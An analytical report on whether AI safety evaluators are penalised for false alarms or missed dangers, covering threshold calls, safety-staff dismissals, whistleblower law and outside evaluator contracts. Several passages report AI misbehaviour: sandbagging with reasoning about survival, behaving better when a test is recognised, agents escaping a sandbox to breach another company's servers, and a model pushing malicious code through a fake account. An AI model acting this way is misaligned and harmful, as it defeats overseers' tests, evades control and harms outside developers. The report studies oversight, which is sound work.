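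The Midas Project thought OpenAI had been too relaxed. Its complaint about missing safeguards depended on whether the model could work independently for long periods. Nolan reported that the group argued an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

OpenAI's own system card partly supports the critics, describing the model's results in the simulated attacks as "suggesting improved long-horizon autonomy". This doesn't prove a miss, because an improved model could still fall short of the level that would require more safeguards, but it shows that the evidence for one threshold decision can weaken the case for another. If OpenAI's hacking evaluators emphasize how long the model can sustain an attack, their colleagues will find it harder to argue that it lacks autonomy.

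Customers bore much of the burden of the High rating. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI delayed full API access, which would let businesses automate the model at scale, and restricted the most sensitive uses to vetted security professionals. Some users had to verify their identity to keep access to the model's advanced hacking abilities. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation into the Midas Project's complaint.

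Later events are only indirect evidence about either call. In August 2026, OpenAI was still treating its new models as High in cybersecurity. A letter about the Hugging Face breach, published by the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026), describes how an OpenAI agent exploited a software flaw to escape its test environment and reach the internet. The breach shows that the danger the disputed safeguards were meant to address was real by the summer, but it involved later models. It also didn't lead to a legal ruling that might have clarified the dispute, because the incident fell outside California's disclosure and enforcement rules, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

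### Filters and models that recognize tests

Someone checking a past threshold decision with the public version of a model may not be testing what the company tested. OpenAI, for example, sends some high-risk hacking requests to a less capable model. An outsider whose requests were rerouted might conclude that GPT-5.3-Codex couldn't hack and that the alarm was false, when a weaker model had answered.

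Refusals can also mislead company evaluators. On one biology test, GPT-5.2 Thinking refused or gave a deliberately limited answer to 30% of the questions, which lowered its score. OpenAI counts such answers as correct when it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, so that safety training doesn't hide a dangerous ability. OpenAI and Anthropic also test versions of their models trained not to refuse.

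These methods don't help if a model deliberately does badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. Apollo Research found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes did this on questions in subjects such as biology and chemistry. In some cases its written reasoning described avoiding restrictions on its deployment as "optimizing for survival". OpenAI was already treating the model as High in biology as a precaution, so sandbagging there couldn't have led the company to skip the safeguards. Sandbagging could matter more for AI research, where OpenAI had ruled out High partly because the model scored about the same as its predecessors or slightly lower. Apollo's finding doesn't show that the model held back on those tests.

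A model may also behave differently because it has recognized a test. This possibility was central to a disagreement between Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute in October 2026. The disagreement was about how models behave, not whether they had crossed a capability threshold, but test recognition affects how much anyone can learn from a reassuring result.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes the incident behind it. In July the institute tested the hacking abilities of seven models in 122 runs. It gave them internet access and turned off the filters that normally block dangerous operations. In ten runs, models took unauthorized actions on the real internet. Nine of those runs were among the 43 runs of Anthropic's Mythos 5.

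In the worst case, Mythos 5 mistook an unrelated developer's software project for part of the exercise. It submitted malicious code, then used a fake account to press for its approval, and continued after another developer warned that the code was malicious. Nobody approved the code, and the institute found no real harm. The instructions for some exercises mistakenly prohibited the only intended route to the solution. In seven of ten such runs, Mythos 5 tried to attack the prohibited route anyway.

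Anthropic and the institute both found that newer models did much less of this. Anthropic suggested that better training may have helped. The institute could not rule out that the newer models were behaving cautiously because they had recognized the evaluation.

The resulting error could be large. If a model breaks the rules in 20% of real tasks but recognizes 90% of tests and always behaves well in those, testers would see it break the rules in only 2% of tests. If its predecessor also broke the rules in 20% of real tasks but never recognized a test, the new model would look ten times safer even though both break the rules equally often in real use.

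The same problem would affect a capability test if the model recognized the test and hid an ability. Repeating the test wouldn't help, because the model could hide the ability every time. Evidence from real use might help, but companies add filters and monitoring before release, so they never observe the unprotected model in ordinary use.

The developer who received the malicious code had not agreed to take part in the institute's evaluation but still bore some of its consequences. The institute has since removed internet access from this type of test. That protects outsiders, but it makes the test less realistic and may make it easier for a model to recognize as a test.

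### Which calls can be scored

The table includes OpenAI's August 2026 decision on GPT-6 Astra, described earlier, and lists the two decisions on GPT-5.3-Codex separately. It sorts the decisions by whether later evidence has established if the model had crossed the threshold.

| Model and threshold | Company's call | Later evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, Critical in cybersecurity | May have crossed | Further tests by OpenAI led it to conclude that the model had crossed | Confirmed, by the company itself |
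| Claude Opus 4, biological weapons | May have crossed | No significant benefit in the laboratory, but the trial was too weak to exclude one | Unresolved, leaning toward not crossed |
| Claude Sonnet 4, biological weapons | Not crossed | The same trial | Unresolved, leaning toward correct |
| ChatGPT agent, High in biology | May have crossed | The laboratory trial used other models | Unresolved |
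| Claude Opus 4.6, AI research | Not crossed | Anthropic replaced the threshold | Unresolved |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, High in cybersecurity | May have crossed | Later models have caused real incidents | Unresolved |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, long-range autonomy | Not shown | OpenAI had no definitive test | Unresolved |

Later evidence has not contradicted any call in the table, but this is little evidence of the evaluators' accuracy. Four of the seven calls claimed only that a model may have crossed a threshold, and a later experiment can't show that such a claim was wrong when the company made it. The confirmed call is also weaker evidence than it appears, because OpenAI both made the call and judged the further tests, and it had already paid for much of the response before it reached its conclusion.

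Precautionary classifications tend to carry over to later models. OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High capability in biology, and it was still treating new models that way in August 2026. The associated safeguards are now a normal part of a release, so the company has little reason to check whether ChatGPT agent needed them.

These decisions aren't a representative sample of evaluators' decisions. They come from two companies that publish unusually detailed evidence, and several concern related models judged by the same staff. In the three precautionary decisions of 2025 and early 2026, the company announced the alarm together with the release, so it had already found a way to launch with safeguards. Alarms that managers rejected or evaluators never raised don't appear in system cards, though they would be the best evidence that career penalties suppress alarms.

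Seven cases would also be too few to show which kind of error is more common, even if each could be scored. For example, five might turn out to be errors, with four false alarms and one miss. A split at least that uneven would occur 38% of the time even if both kinds of error were equally common.

A larger number of false alarms also would not prove that evaluators were too cautious. In the earlier invented example, where a miss was 20 times as harmful as a false alarm, the evaluator whose penalties matched the harm to society would raise about 24 false alarms per 100 models and miss fewer than one dangerous model. To detect a bias, researchers would need to know how likely evaluators thought it was, at each decision, that the model had crossed the threshold, and system cards rarely include that number.

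## What has happened to company staff who raised alarms or missed dangers

Since 2024, several safety researchers have left AI companies amid public disputes, and critics often cite their departures as proof that companies punish staff who raise alarms. None of the best-known cases began with a judgment about whether a model had crossed a dangerous-capability threshold, so they are only indirect evidence about career penalties for evaluators.

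### The OpenAI dismissals of October 2026

On October 1, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired three members of its safety staff. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) identifies them as Jasmine Wang, a program manager on the safety team, and Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, who had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face breach in July. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to audit the incident independently.

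None of these jobs, as described, involved judging whether a model had crossed a capability threshold. Korbak and Balesni were investigating an accident, and Balesni was also working with other companies on a safeguards question, how to keep AI models easy to monitor. But internal evaluators may also talk to METR and handle secrets about unreleased models, so they have reason to care how OpenAI treats colleagues who do the same.

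OpenAI first said that the three had mishandled sensitive information and broken the company's trust. Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said OpenAI accused her of opening an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her access for recruiting, and IT staff never acted on her request to remove it. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

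On October 8 the three fired researchers published a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. They denied any wrongdoing in their dealings with METR. They also denied leaking concerns about the monitoring of GPT-6 Astra to The Information, which published an article on the subject on September 1. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the letter said that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. The three feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to justify ending its work with METR or restricting outside auditors.

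OpenAI replied the next day in a statement quoted in BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026): "We have not and do not terminate any of our employees for raising concerns." The company said its investigation had found a significant breach of trust beyond what the three had disclosed, but it didn't describe the breach. It also praised their willingness to speak up. OpenAI told Fortune that it had found a pattern of violations, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI's explanation conflicts with Korbak's account, and if the company gave him its reason only verbally, there may be no document to settle the matter.

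On October 22, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's security staff had asked the researchers to unlock their personal phones, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026). The staff found that some of the researchers had turned on disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside AI safety researcher. OpenAI considered Signal unapproved but said its use was not the only reason for the dismissals. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reported that OpenAI suspected the three of leaking model designs. The researchers say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company.

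If the messages are gone, neither side can use them to show whether the researchers shared secrets. OpenAI had some reason to worry about leaks, because the dismissals followed the arrest of one of its engineers, who was accused of bugging an executive meeting room. But if many employees used Signal to talk to outside researchers and OpenAI fired only those who had raised uncomfortable questions, the three would have been penalized for bad news even though they had also broken a rule.

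Twenty House Democrats led by Representative Greg Casar wrote to OpenAI on October 29, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026). They asked what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why it justified firing them. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else who had raised safety concerns or spoken to safety groups, and requested answers by November 13. OpenAI signed the agreements with outside assessors in November, so it did not end outside evaluation as the three researchers had feared.

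The dismissals could affect evaluators even if OpenAI's account is accurate. The three wrote in their letter that communications about the firings were making current employees afraid to speak. Wang warned that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups could be fired next.

Suppose an evaluator concludes from the episode that an unwelcome report carries a 1 in 50 chance of dismissal, and counts dismissal as 25 units of penalty. Every alarm, correct or mistaken, then carries an extra expected penalty of 0.5 units. In the earlier invented case where misses rarely come to light, this would raise the evaluator's cutoff from 67% to 83%. An evaluator who believed OpenAI's explanation would have no reason to change the cutoff, because following the information rules would avoid the extra risk.

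### Leopold Aschenbrenner

OpenAI had been in a similar dispute two years earlier. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* relayed a 2024 report that the company had dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking information. Silicon UK noted at the time that it wasn't clear what they had allegedly leaked. Aschenbrenner had belonged to the Superalignment team, which was developing ways to control future AI systems far more capable than people, rather than testing whether current models had crossed a capability threshold.

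Aschenbrenner later gave his own account in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, which thezvi's *OpenAI #8* discusses. He said OpenAI gave him a warning for sending board members a memo that criticized its security, and later told him the memo was a major reason for his dismissal. He also said the supposed leak was a planning document about safety that he had shared with three outside researchers after removing a sensitive detail. OpenAI denied that his security concerns had led to his dismissal.

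In both this case and the 2026 one, OpenAI said that safety researchers had mishandled information, and the researchers replied that they had removed anything sensitive and that the company disliked what they were saying. OpenAI may be using its information rules to get rid of critics. Or it may be applying strict rules evenly and disciplining safety researchers more often because they consult outsiders more than most employees do.

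Aschenbrenner later founded an investment fund focused on AI. His dismissal evidently didn't ruin his career, but few dismissed researchers could expect to do as well.

### Jacob Coxon

Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after only four months and gave up his equity, according to *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026). He warned that AI might kill everyone by the end of the decade, and dozens of members of Congress then called for urgent action. He worked on pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model, which did not involve judging whether a model had crossed a dangerous-capability threshold.

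He lost the equity because he left, and there is no sign that Anthropic was punishing him for his views. Two Anthropic researchers, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly agreed with him while still working there. Anthropic's chief executive gives similar warnings, so an employee who predicts disaster isn't necessarily defying management. Management might be less receptive to an evaluator who says that next week's launch must wait.

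The attention didn't improve Coxon's standing with everyone. A senior House Democrat told Solender anonymously that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. Losing credibility could seriously hurt an evaluator, even one with millions of new readers, because evaluators need people to believe what they say about the next model.

### Whether anyone paid for the July breach

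The Hugging Face breach might have harmed the careers of OpenAI staff who failed to foresee it, but the press accounts of the October dismissals don't name anyone whom OpenAI penalized for that. OpenAI's agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to enter Hugging Face's servers, where they looked for information they needed for a task. OpenAI later paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, according to the House Democrats' letter.

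Two OpenAI employees warned executives months before the breach that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests, according to the House letter, which cites the New York Times. The executives replied that tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. OpenAI didn't mention these warnings when it answered an earlier letter from Casar on August 31.

The later careers of these two employees would be unusually good evidence about penalties for reporting bad news, because events supported their warning. Constantin's article doesn't identify them or say what has happened to them since.

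OpenAI also said in October that its new monitors flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead when it replayed the incident. This suggests better monitoring could have stopped the breach, though engineers who already know what happened can build a monitor that catches it. The replay also makes it harder to excuse the failure as unforeseeable.

No individual has visibly been blamed, and there are several possible reasons. OpenAI may have disciplined someone privately or decided that its procedures were at fault. If executives had chosen speed after being warned, punishing a tester would also have drawn attention to their own decision. OpenAI's preparedness team was reportedly broken up in the same month as the breach, which the company disputes, but the timing alone doesn't show that the breakup was a penalty for missing the danger.

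OpenAI was already treating new models as High in cybersecurity, so the breach did not involve a wrong threshold call either. OpenAI underestimated what the agents might do during a test and how closely it needed to watch them. The episode is therefore only weak evidence against the view that a missed catastrophe would end an evaluator's career, particularly because the damage was far smaller than the disasters that thresholds are meant to prevent.

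### Stated reasons and alleged ones

OpenAI fired another safety executive, Ryan Beiermeister, in early 2026. She had opposed the company's plan to allow sexual content in ChatGPT, according to Landymore in *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT’s “Adult Mode”*. OpenAI said it fired her for sexually discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Her objection was about what a product should offer, not whether a model had a dangerous capability.

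| Person | Reason the company gave | Reason alleged by the person or critics |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | Breach of confidentiality | Bad news, or close work with METR |
| Balesni | Breach of confidentiality | Bad news |
| Wang | Breach of confidentiality | Bad news, or close work with outside groups |
| Aschenbrenner | Breach of confidentiality | Bad news, in a memo on security |
| Beiermeister | Sex discrimination | Dissent inside the company |
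| Coxon | None, because he resigned | Public dissent |

Nobody in the table lost a job for making a wrong call, even according to the company, but companies may still penalize mistaken evaluators in less visible ways. A manager who has lost confidence in someone's judgment can assign the next evaluation to a colleague without journalists hearing about it. Companies also have little reason to announce that they denied an employee a promotion over a false alarm, since that would discourage others from raising alarms and might invite a lawsuit.

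Most of the alleged reasons for these departures involve bad news, but both the people making the allegations and the company have an interest in how outsiders see the departures. In the four confidentiality cases, a neutral investigator would need to see the messages or documents, the rule in force at the time and how the company treated comparable breaches.

### Why the cases don't give a rate

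Nobody publishes the number of employees who raised alarms and kept their jobs, which is needed to estimate how often an alarm leads to a penalty. Suppose a company dismisses 4% of its staff each year for reasons unrelated to safety. If 100 employees raise unwelcome concerns in a year, the company will probably fire about four of them anyway, and all four may suspect retaliation. If only ten employees raised concerns and the company fired four of them, coincidence would be a poor explanation.

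The number of people penalized is uncertain too, because some employees leave quietly and others stay but lose influence. Even insiders can't always explain a departure. In August, Fortune (2024) asked Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI that spring, about a series of resignations among its safety researchers. He couldn't explain all of them, but he suspected that his former colleagues shared his belief that OpenAI was close to building powerful AI and wasn't ready for it. He also described a "chilling effect" on employees who tried to publish research on the risks.

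News coverage distorts the picture further, because journalists rarely hear about evaluators whose managers thanked them for raising an alarm. Fortune (2024) grouped Aschenbrenner's firing with the departures of Kokotajlo and several other researchers as signs that OpenAI's safety team was being depleted. The resignations and the firing may have a common cause, but they can't be added together to measure a penalty for raising alarms.

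Personnel records could show whether evaluators are penalized for false alarms or misses. Each time a company decides whether a model has crossed a dangerous-capability threshold, it could record who ran the tests, how likely each evaluator said a crossing was, and what each recommended. An independent researcher could then track the evaluators' performance ratings, pay, promotions, assignments and departures over the next few years. The most useful comparison would be between evaluators who had similar evidence but made different recommendations. Where later tests showed whether the model had crossed the threshold, the researcher could also check whether evaluators who raised correct alarms did better than those who raised false ones.

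Disciplinary records would help resolve disputes like the one at OpenAI. They would show how many employees had used unapproved apps or shared documents with outsiders, and whether those who had never raised a safety concern received only a warning.

Dismissals are rare, so a study of dismissals alone would need many people. If the normal rate were 4% a year and raising an alarm doubled it to 8%, researchers would need about 550 people who had raised an alarm and 550 who had not to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would probably have to pool records from several companies over several years. Performance ratings and work assignments would be more informative in a small group, because every evaluator has them.

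### What whistleblower laws protect

In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter about their inability to warn the public. According to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, they complained that confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing concerns. They also argued that ordinary whistleblower protections cover illegal activity, but many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

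California's SB 53 partly fills this gap. It prohibits developers of the most advanced models from retaliating against certain employees who report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. It also protects these employees when they report that the company has broken SB 53, for example by failing to follow its published safety framework.

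The protection covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, a description that fits internal evaluators well. They can report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

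A good-faith but mistaken alarm can qualify for protection, because the employee needs only "reasonable cause to believe" that the information reveals a danger or a violation. An evaluator who tells a manager that a model can help novices make a weapon should be protected if the test results reasonably supported that conclusion, even if a later trial contradicts it. An evaluator who ignored obvious flaws in the test would have a weaker case.

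The law protects precautionary calls less clearly. An evaluator who writes only that the tests can't rule out that a model has crossed a threshold has not clearly identified a specific and substantial danger. The report might still qualify for protection if the company's framework required safeguards in that situation and the company had skipped them, because the evaluator would have reason to believe the company was breaking the law. The framework's wording can therefore affect evaluators' legal protection as well as their judgments.

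SB 53 also makes it easier to prove retaliation. Once an employee shows that a protected report probably contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. A breach of confidentiality could be such a reason. If a case like the October dismissals went to court under SB 53, the outcome could depend on how the company treated other employees who broke the same rules.

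The law doesn't list METR, Greenblatt or journalists as recipients, so an employee who takes a concern only to them can't rely on its protection. Federal trade secret law gives people immunity when they confidentially disclose a secret to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law, but that immunity doesn't cover telling an outside evaluator.

An older California law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects any employee who reports what they reasonably believe is a violation of law, even if reporting it is part of their job. The EU's whistleblower directive protects people who had reasonable grounds to believe that what they reported was true, and it covers reports of AI Act violations. Both laws can therefore protect someone who was honestly mistaken, but only if the alarm concerns a breach of the law, and a dangerous capability is not in itself illegal.

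None of these laws helps an evaluator who honestly clears a model that turns out to be dangerous, because they have reported no danger or violation. To the extent that the laws work, they reduce the penalties for both correct and mistaken alarms but leave the penalty for a miss unchanged, which should make evaluators more willing to raise an alarm. But an evaluator who loses the respect of colleagues, or whose manager stops assigning them important work, may find retaliation hard to prove. Suing a former employer can also take years and may discourage other employers from hiring the evaluator.

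## What outside evaluators stand to lose

An AI company can't fire an outside evaluator, but it can stop inviting them to test its models. It also decides which version of a model they see, how long they can test it, whether they get free use of it and what they may publish. An evaluator who has built a staff and a reputation on testing unreleased models could lose both if the invitations stopped.

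### From informal pilots to contracts

METR and its predecessor tested early versions of GPT-4 and Claude, and some people took this to mean that METR had audited them. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* corrected this and described the projects as informal pilots or research collaborations. Nondisclosure agreements covered all the work, and METR had neither the right nor the duty to tell outsiders what it found. Nobody had formally agreed to use its results when deciding whether to release a model. In the GPT-4 project, the testers couldn't fine-tune the model and never saw the final version, which was better at solving problems.

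Under those terms, the evaluator could report its findings only to the company, so an unwelcome finding couldn't embarrass the company in public or earn the evaluator credit elsewhere.

The terms were more formal by November 2025, when OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with outside testers in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Testers could use their results in noncommercial research but had to submit each publication to OpenAI and get its written approval first. OpenAI said it checked publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and it listed reports by METR, Apollo Research and Irregular published after such checks.

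The contracts treated the outputs of unreleased models as confidential, along with anything a tester discovered by using them. One excerpt exempted results from a version OpenAI had released publicly. If OpenAI shelved a model because of a tester's alarm, the exemption would never apply. The alarms that most changed the company's plans would therefore be the hardest for an evaluator to publish and get credit for. One contract ended the duty of confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets. Another treated its own terms as confidential, which helps explain why outsiders know so little about these arrangements.

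OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or in credits for using its models, though some decline. It says no payment depends on the results. But a company can pay an assessor in full for an unwelcome assessment and then not commission another from them.

Secrecy also limits who can check an evaluator's work. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted end, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. Few of their colleagues could notice a mistake, or defend them from firsthand knowledge if they are right and the company disagrees.

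### The dispute over publication

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving embedded evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. He compared them to supervisors regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejected the comparison because Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had over it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar pledge on September 12. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) reported that a letter backed by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton listed conditions in response.

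Both companies also promised evaluators freedom to publish. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026), Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. But two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Stan (2026), summarizing the report in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, wrote that both still wanted strict control on October 5. By October 8, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed.

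The companies worried that embedded staff could take trade secrets to rivals. They have some reason to worry, since METR works with several competing companies and people move between evaluators and AI companies. Curi noted that an Anthropic employee had recently left to join METR. Outsiders may also try to steal what evaluators know. In August, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key for using public models and later probed its systems, although it believed they had not reached anything sensitive.

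The negotiators discussed having company employees watch the embedded teams at work. This might prevent leaks, but it would also show the company which staff had told the evaluators about problems. After OpenAI dismissed METR's technical contact in October, employees might be especially wary of speaking in front of an observer.

They also discussed barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time, which could make evaluators more dependent on a single company. Suppose an evaluator works with only one company, and the risk of losing access adds 0.5 to the expected penalty for any alarm. The cutoff then rises from 67% to 83%, as it did with the fear of dismissal in the earlier invented case. If the evaluator instead works equally with four companies and only one would retaliate, the extra penalty is a quarter as large and the cutoff is 71%.

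METR has worked with at least five AI companies, so it could probably survive losing any one of them. A new evaluator with a single client might not survive losing it.

Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish. With new ones, it kept the right to review and approve reports while they learned how its models worked. Evaluators would thus face the most control before they had built much of a reputation. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove secret details, not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could tell readers when it made large cuts. That would be a considerable change from the contracts it published in 2025.

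Trade secrets are hard to separate from evidence of danger, even with goodwill on both sides. To show that a model speeds up AI research, for example, an evaluator might need to describe the experiments it ran and the improvements it found, which competitors would also want to know. A person who knew of past dealings with the companies told Reuters that this overlap can lead to arguments and redactions.

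### METR at Anthropic

*Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave METR's embedded team of six equipment, workspace and the use of internal tools in October, but kept the authority to require some redactions. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto the team's conclusions. Anthropic said it needed the authority to redact because some of the information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of its computing and training, was commercially sensitive.

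METR published one more review under older terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have blocked their review or removed any part of it. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers made minor changes in response to its comments but changed no conclusions. A week earlier, Anthropic had told Reuters that its established evaluators decided what to publish. That statement describes Anthropic's conduct in this case more accurately than it describes METR's rights. Even an unused veto can affect a report if evaluators soften their drafts to avoid a dispute.

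METR published two assessments on November 5 that drew on its wider access. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July 15 models were low, but METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR made this finding public while it had staff inside the company, and the finding, like a precautionary call, is hard to prove wrong.

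The other assessment, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR reports that Anthropic let it share its main conclusions about risk but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. METR added that much of the missing evidence was open to several interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were also very uncertain about it.

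METR could therefore state its conclusions but not fully defend them. Critics who suspected it of exaggerating or of being too lenient couldn't check the evidence. Redactions make both false alarms and misses harder to discover, so careless evaluators are less likely to be blamed and careful ones are less likely to get credit.

Redactions can also make a company's penalty for bad news more influential, because an evaluator whose errors are less likely to be discovered worries less about being wrong. In the invented case, halving the chance of discovering each kind of error would leave the cutoff at 67% if there were no penalty for bad news. With an extra penalty of 0.5 for any alarm, it would raise the cutoff from 83% to 100%.

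### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI's November agreements are with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI as offering them access to some of the resources its researchers use, depending on the assessment, including source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with staff. The first assessments focus on safeguards and on alignment, meaning whether models behave as their developers intend. The agreements therefore give the four groups more access than most outside evaluators have had, but don't give them the job of deciding whether a model has crossed a capability threshold.

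Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for misbehavior in the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far and can set its own priorities within the agreed access. It has also provisionally agreed to test OpenAI's monitoring again.

Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models, will mainly advise OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. He relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. An evaluator could gain from pleasing a client that might buy it, but Goodfire's refusal suggests it has other priorities.

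The table compares what companies could withhold under several of these arrangements.

| Arrangement | What the company could withhold | What the evaluator could disclose |
|---|---|---|
| METR's early work on GPT-4 and Claude | All findings | Nothing without permission |
| OpenAI's contract excerpts, published in 2025 | Approval of any publication, and results from unreleased models | Approved work, and under one excerpt, results from public versions |
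| METR's review of Anthropic, October 20, 2026 | The whole review or any part | The review, including a statement that Anthropic removed nothing |
| METR's assessments of Anthropic, November 5, 2026 | Nonpublic information, including evidence | Its main conclusions, and whether redactions affected them |
| Apollo at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Confidential information, including evidence, and formal confirmation of what employees said | Its conclusions, the effect of redactions and any refusal to confirm |

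OpenAI can't ask Apollo to remove a finding simply because it is unfavorable. But an unfavorable finding may also contain confidential information, and then it is hard to tell why the company wants it removed. Apollo has the right to explain how redactions affect its conclusions, which gives readers some warning.

Apollo also can't publish information based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from rumors and misunderstandings. But if an employee describes a problem that left no written record, Apollo may be able to say only that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

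A four-month assignment also makes it easy for the company to end the relationship. It can let the agreement expire, choose another evaluator and cite a change in priorities, and outsiders would have little evidence of a penalty.

### What companies do with the findings

*Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a November 2026 Belfer Center study by Stephen Casper and three co-authors, examines whether AI companies act on outside evaluations. The researchers collected 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organizations published between March 2023 and August 2026, and found 1,120 distinct findings about advanced models in them. They classified 211 of these findings as adverse, meaning that tests of an identifiable model or developer had revealed a possible safety hazard by the standards of the companies' own policies.

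Of these, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. The researchers then looked for a specific and proportionate public response, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company had to document the response and explicitly attribute it to the finding. The researchers found no such response for 154 of the 179 findings (86%). They also found that 40 of the 211 adverse findings had influenced policy, but only one case involved binding action.

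The study therefore shows that outside findings have few visible consequences, but companies may have acted on some of the 154. A company might fix a problem quietly, or announce a new safeguard without mentioning the evaluator who prompted it. If companies had acted on half of the 154, the true response rate would be 57% instead of 14%.

The study also does not show that companies penalize evaluators, because it tracks what happened after each finding, not how the company treated the people who made it. A company could ignore a finding and still give the evaluator early access to its next model, or it could fix the problem immediately and never contact the evaluator again. Some of the academics may have tested only public models and so had no special access to lose.

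Weak responses could even make it safer to report a danger, because few employees have reason to resent a finding that doesn't delay a launch or cost the company money. But the evaluator doesn't get the credit that a visible fix would bring. An evaluator who expects to be ignored may also put less effort into a difficult test, which would cause more misses even without any penalty.

The same collection of findings could help measure penalties. Researchers could record whether each evaluator got early access to the company's next few models, then compare those who had reported adverse findings with those who had reported reassuring ones. They would need to account for the evaluators' skill and the company's changing needs, and to know which invitations evaluators had declined.

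### Lost access and missed dangers

METR's recent history suggests that companies don't always cut off evaluators who criticize them. In March 2026, it reported several new vulnerabilities in Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, and concluded that the company's evidence didn't adequately support that claim.

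METR objected that Anthropic had surveyed too few of its staff, offered answer options that were too coarse and framed the questions poorly. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because other evidence had appeared since the model's release. After Anthropic prepared changes to its report, METR published an updated review but kept the original review public and recommended that people read the original.

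Anthropic kept working with METR afterward. METR evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September and moved into Anthropic's offices in October. OpenAI likewise signed its agreement with METR less than four weeks after METR reported new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring.

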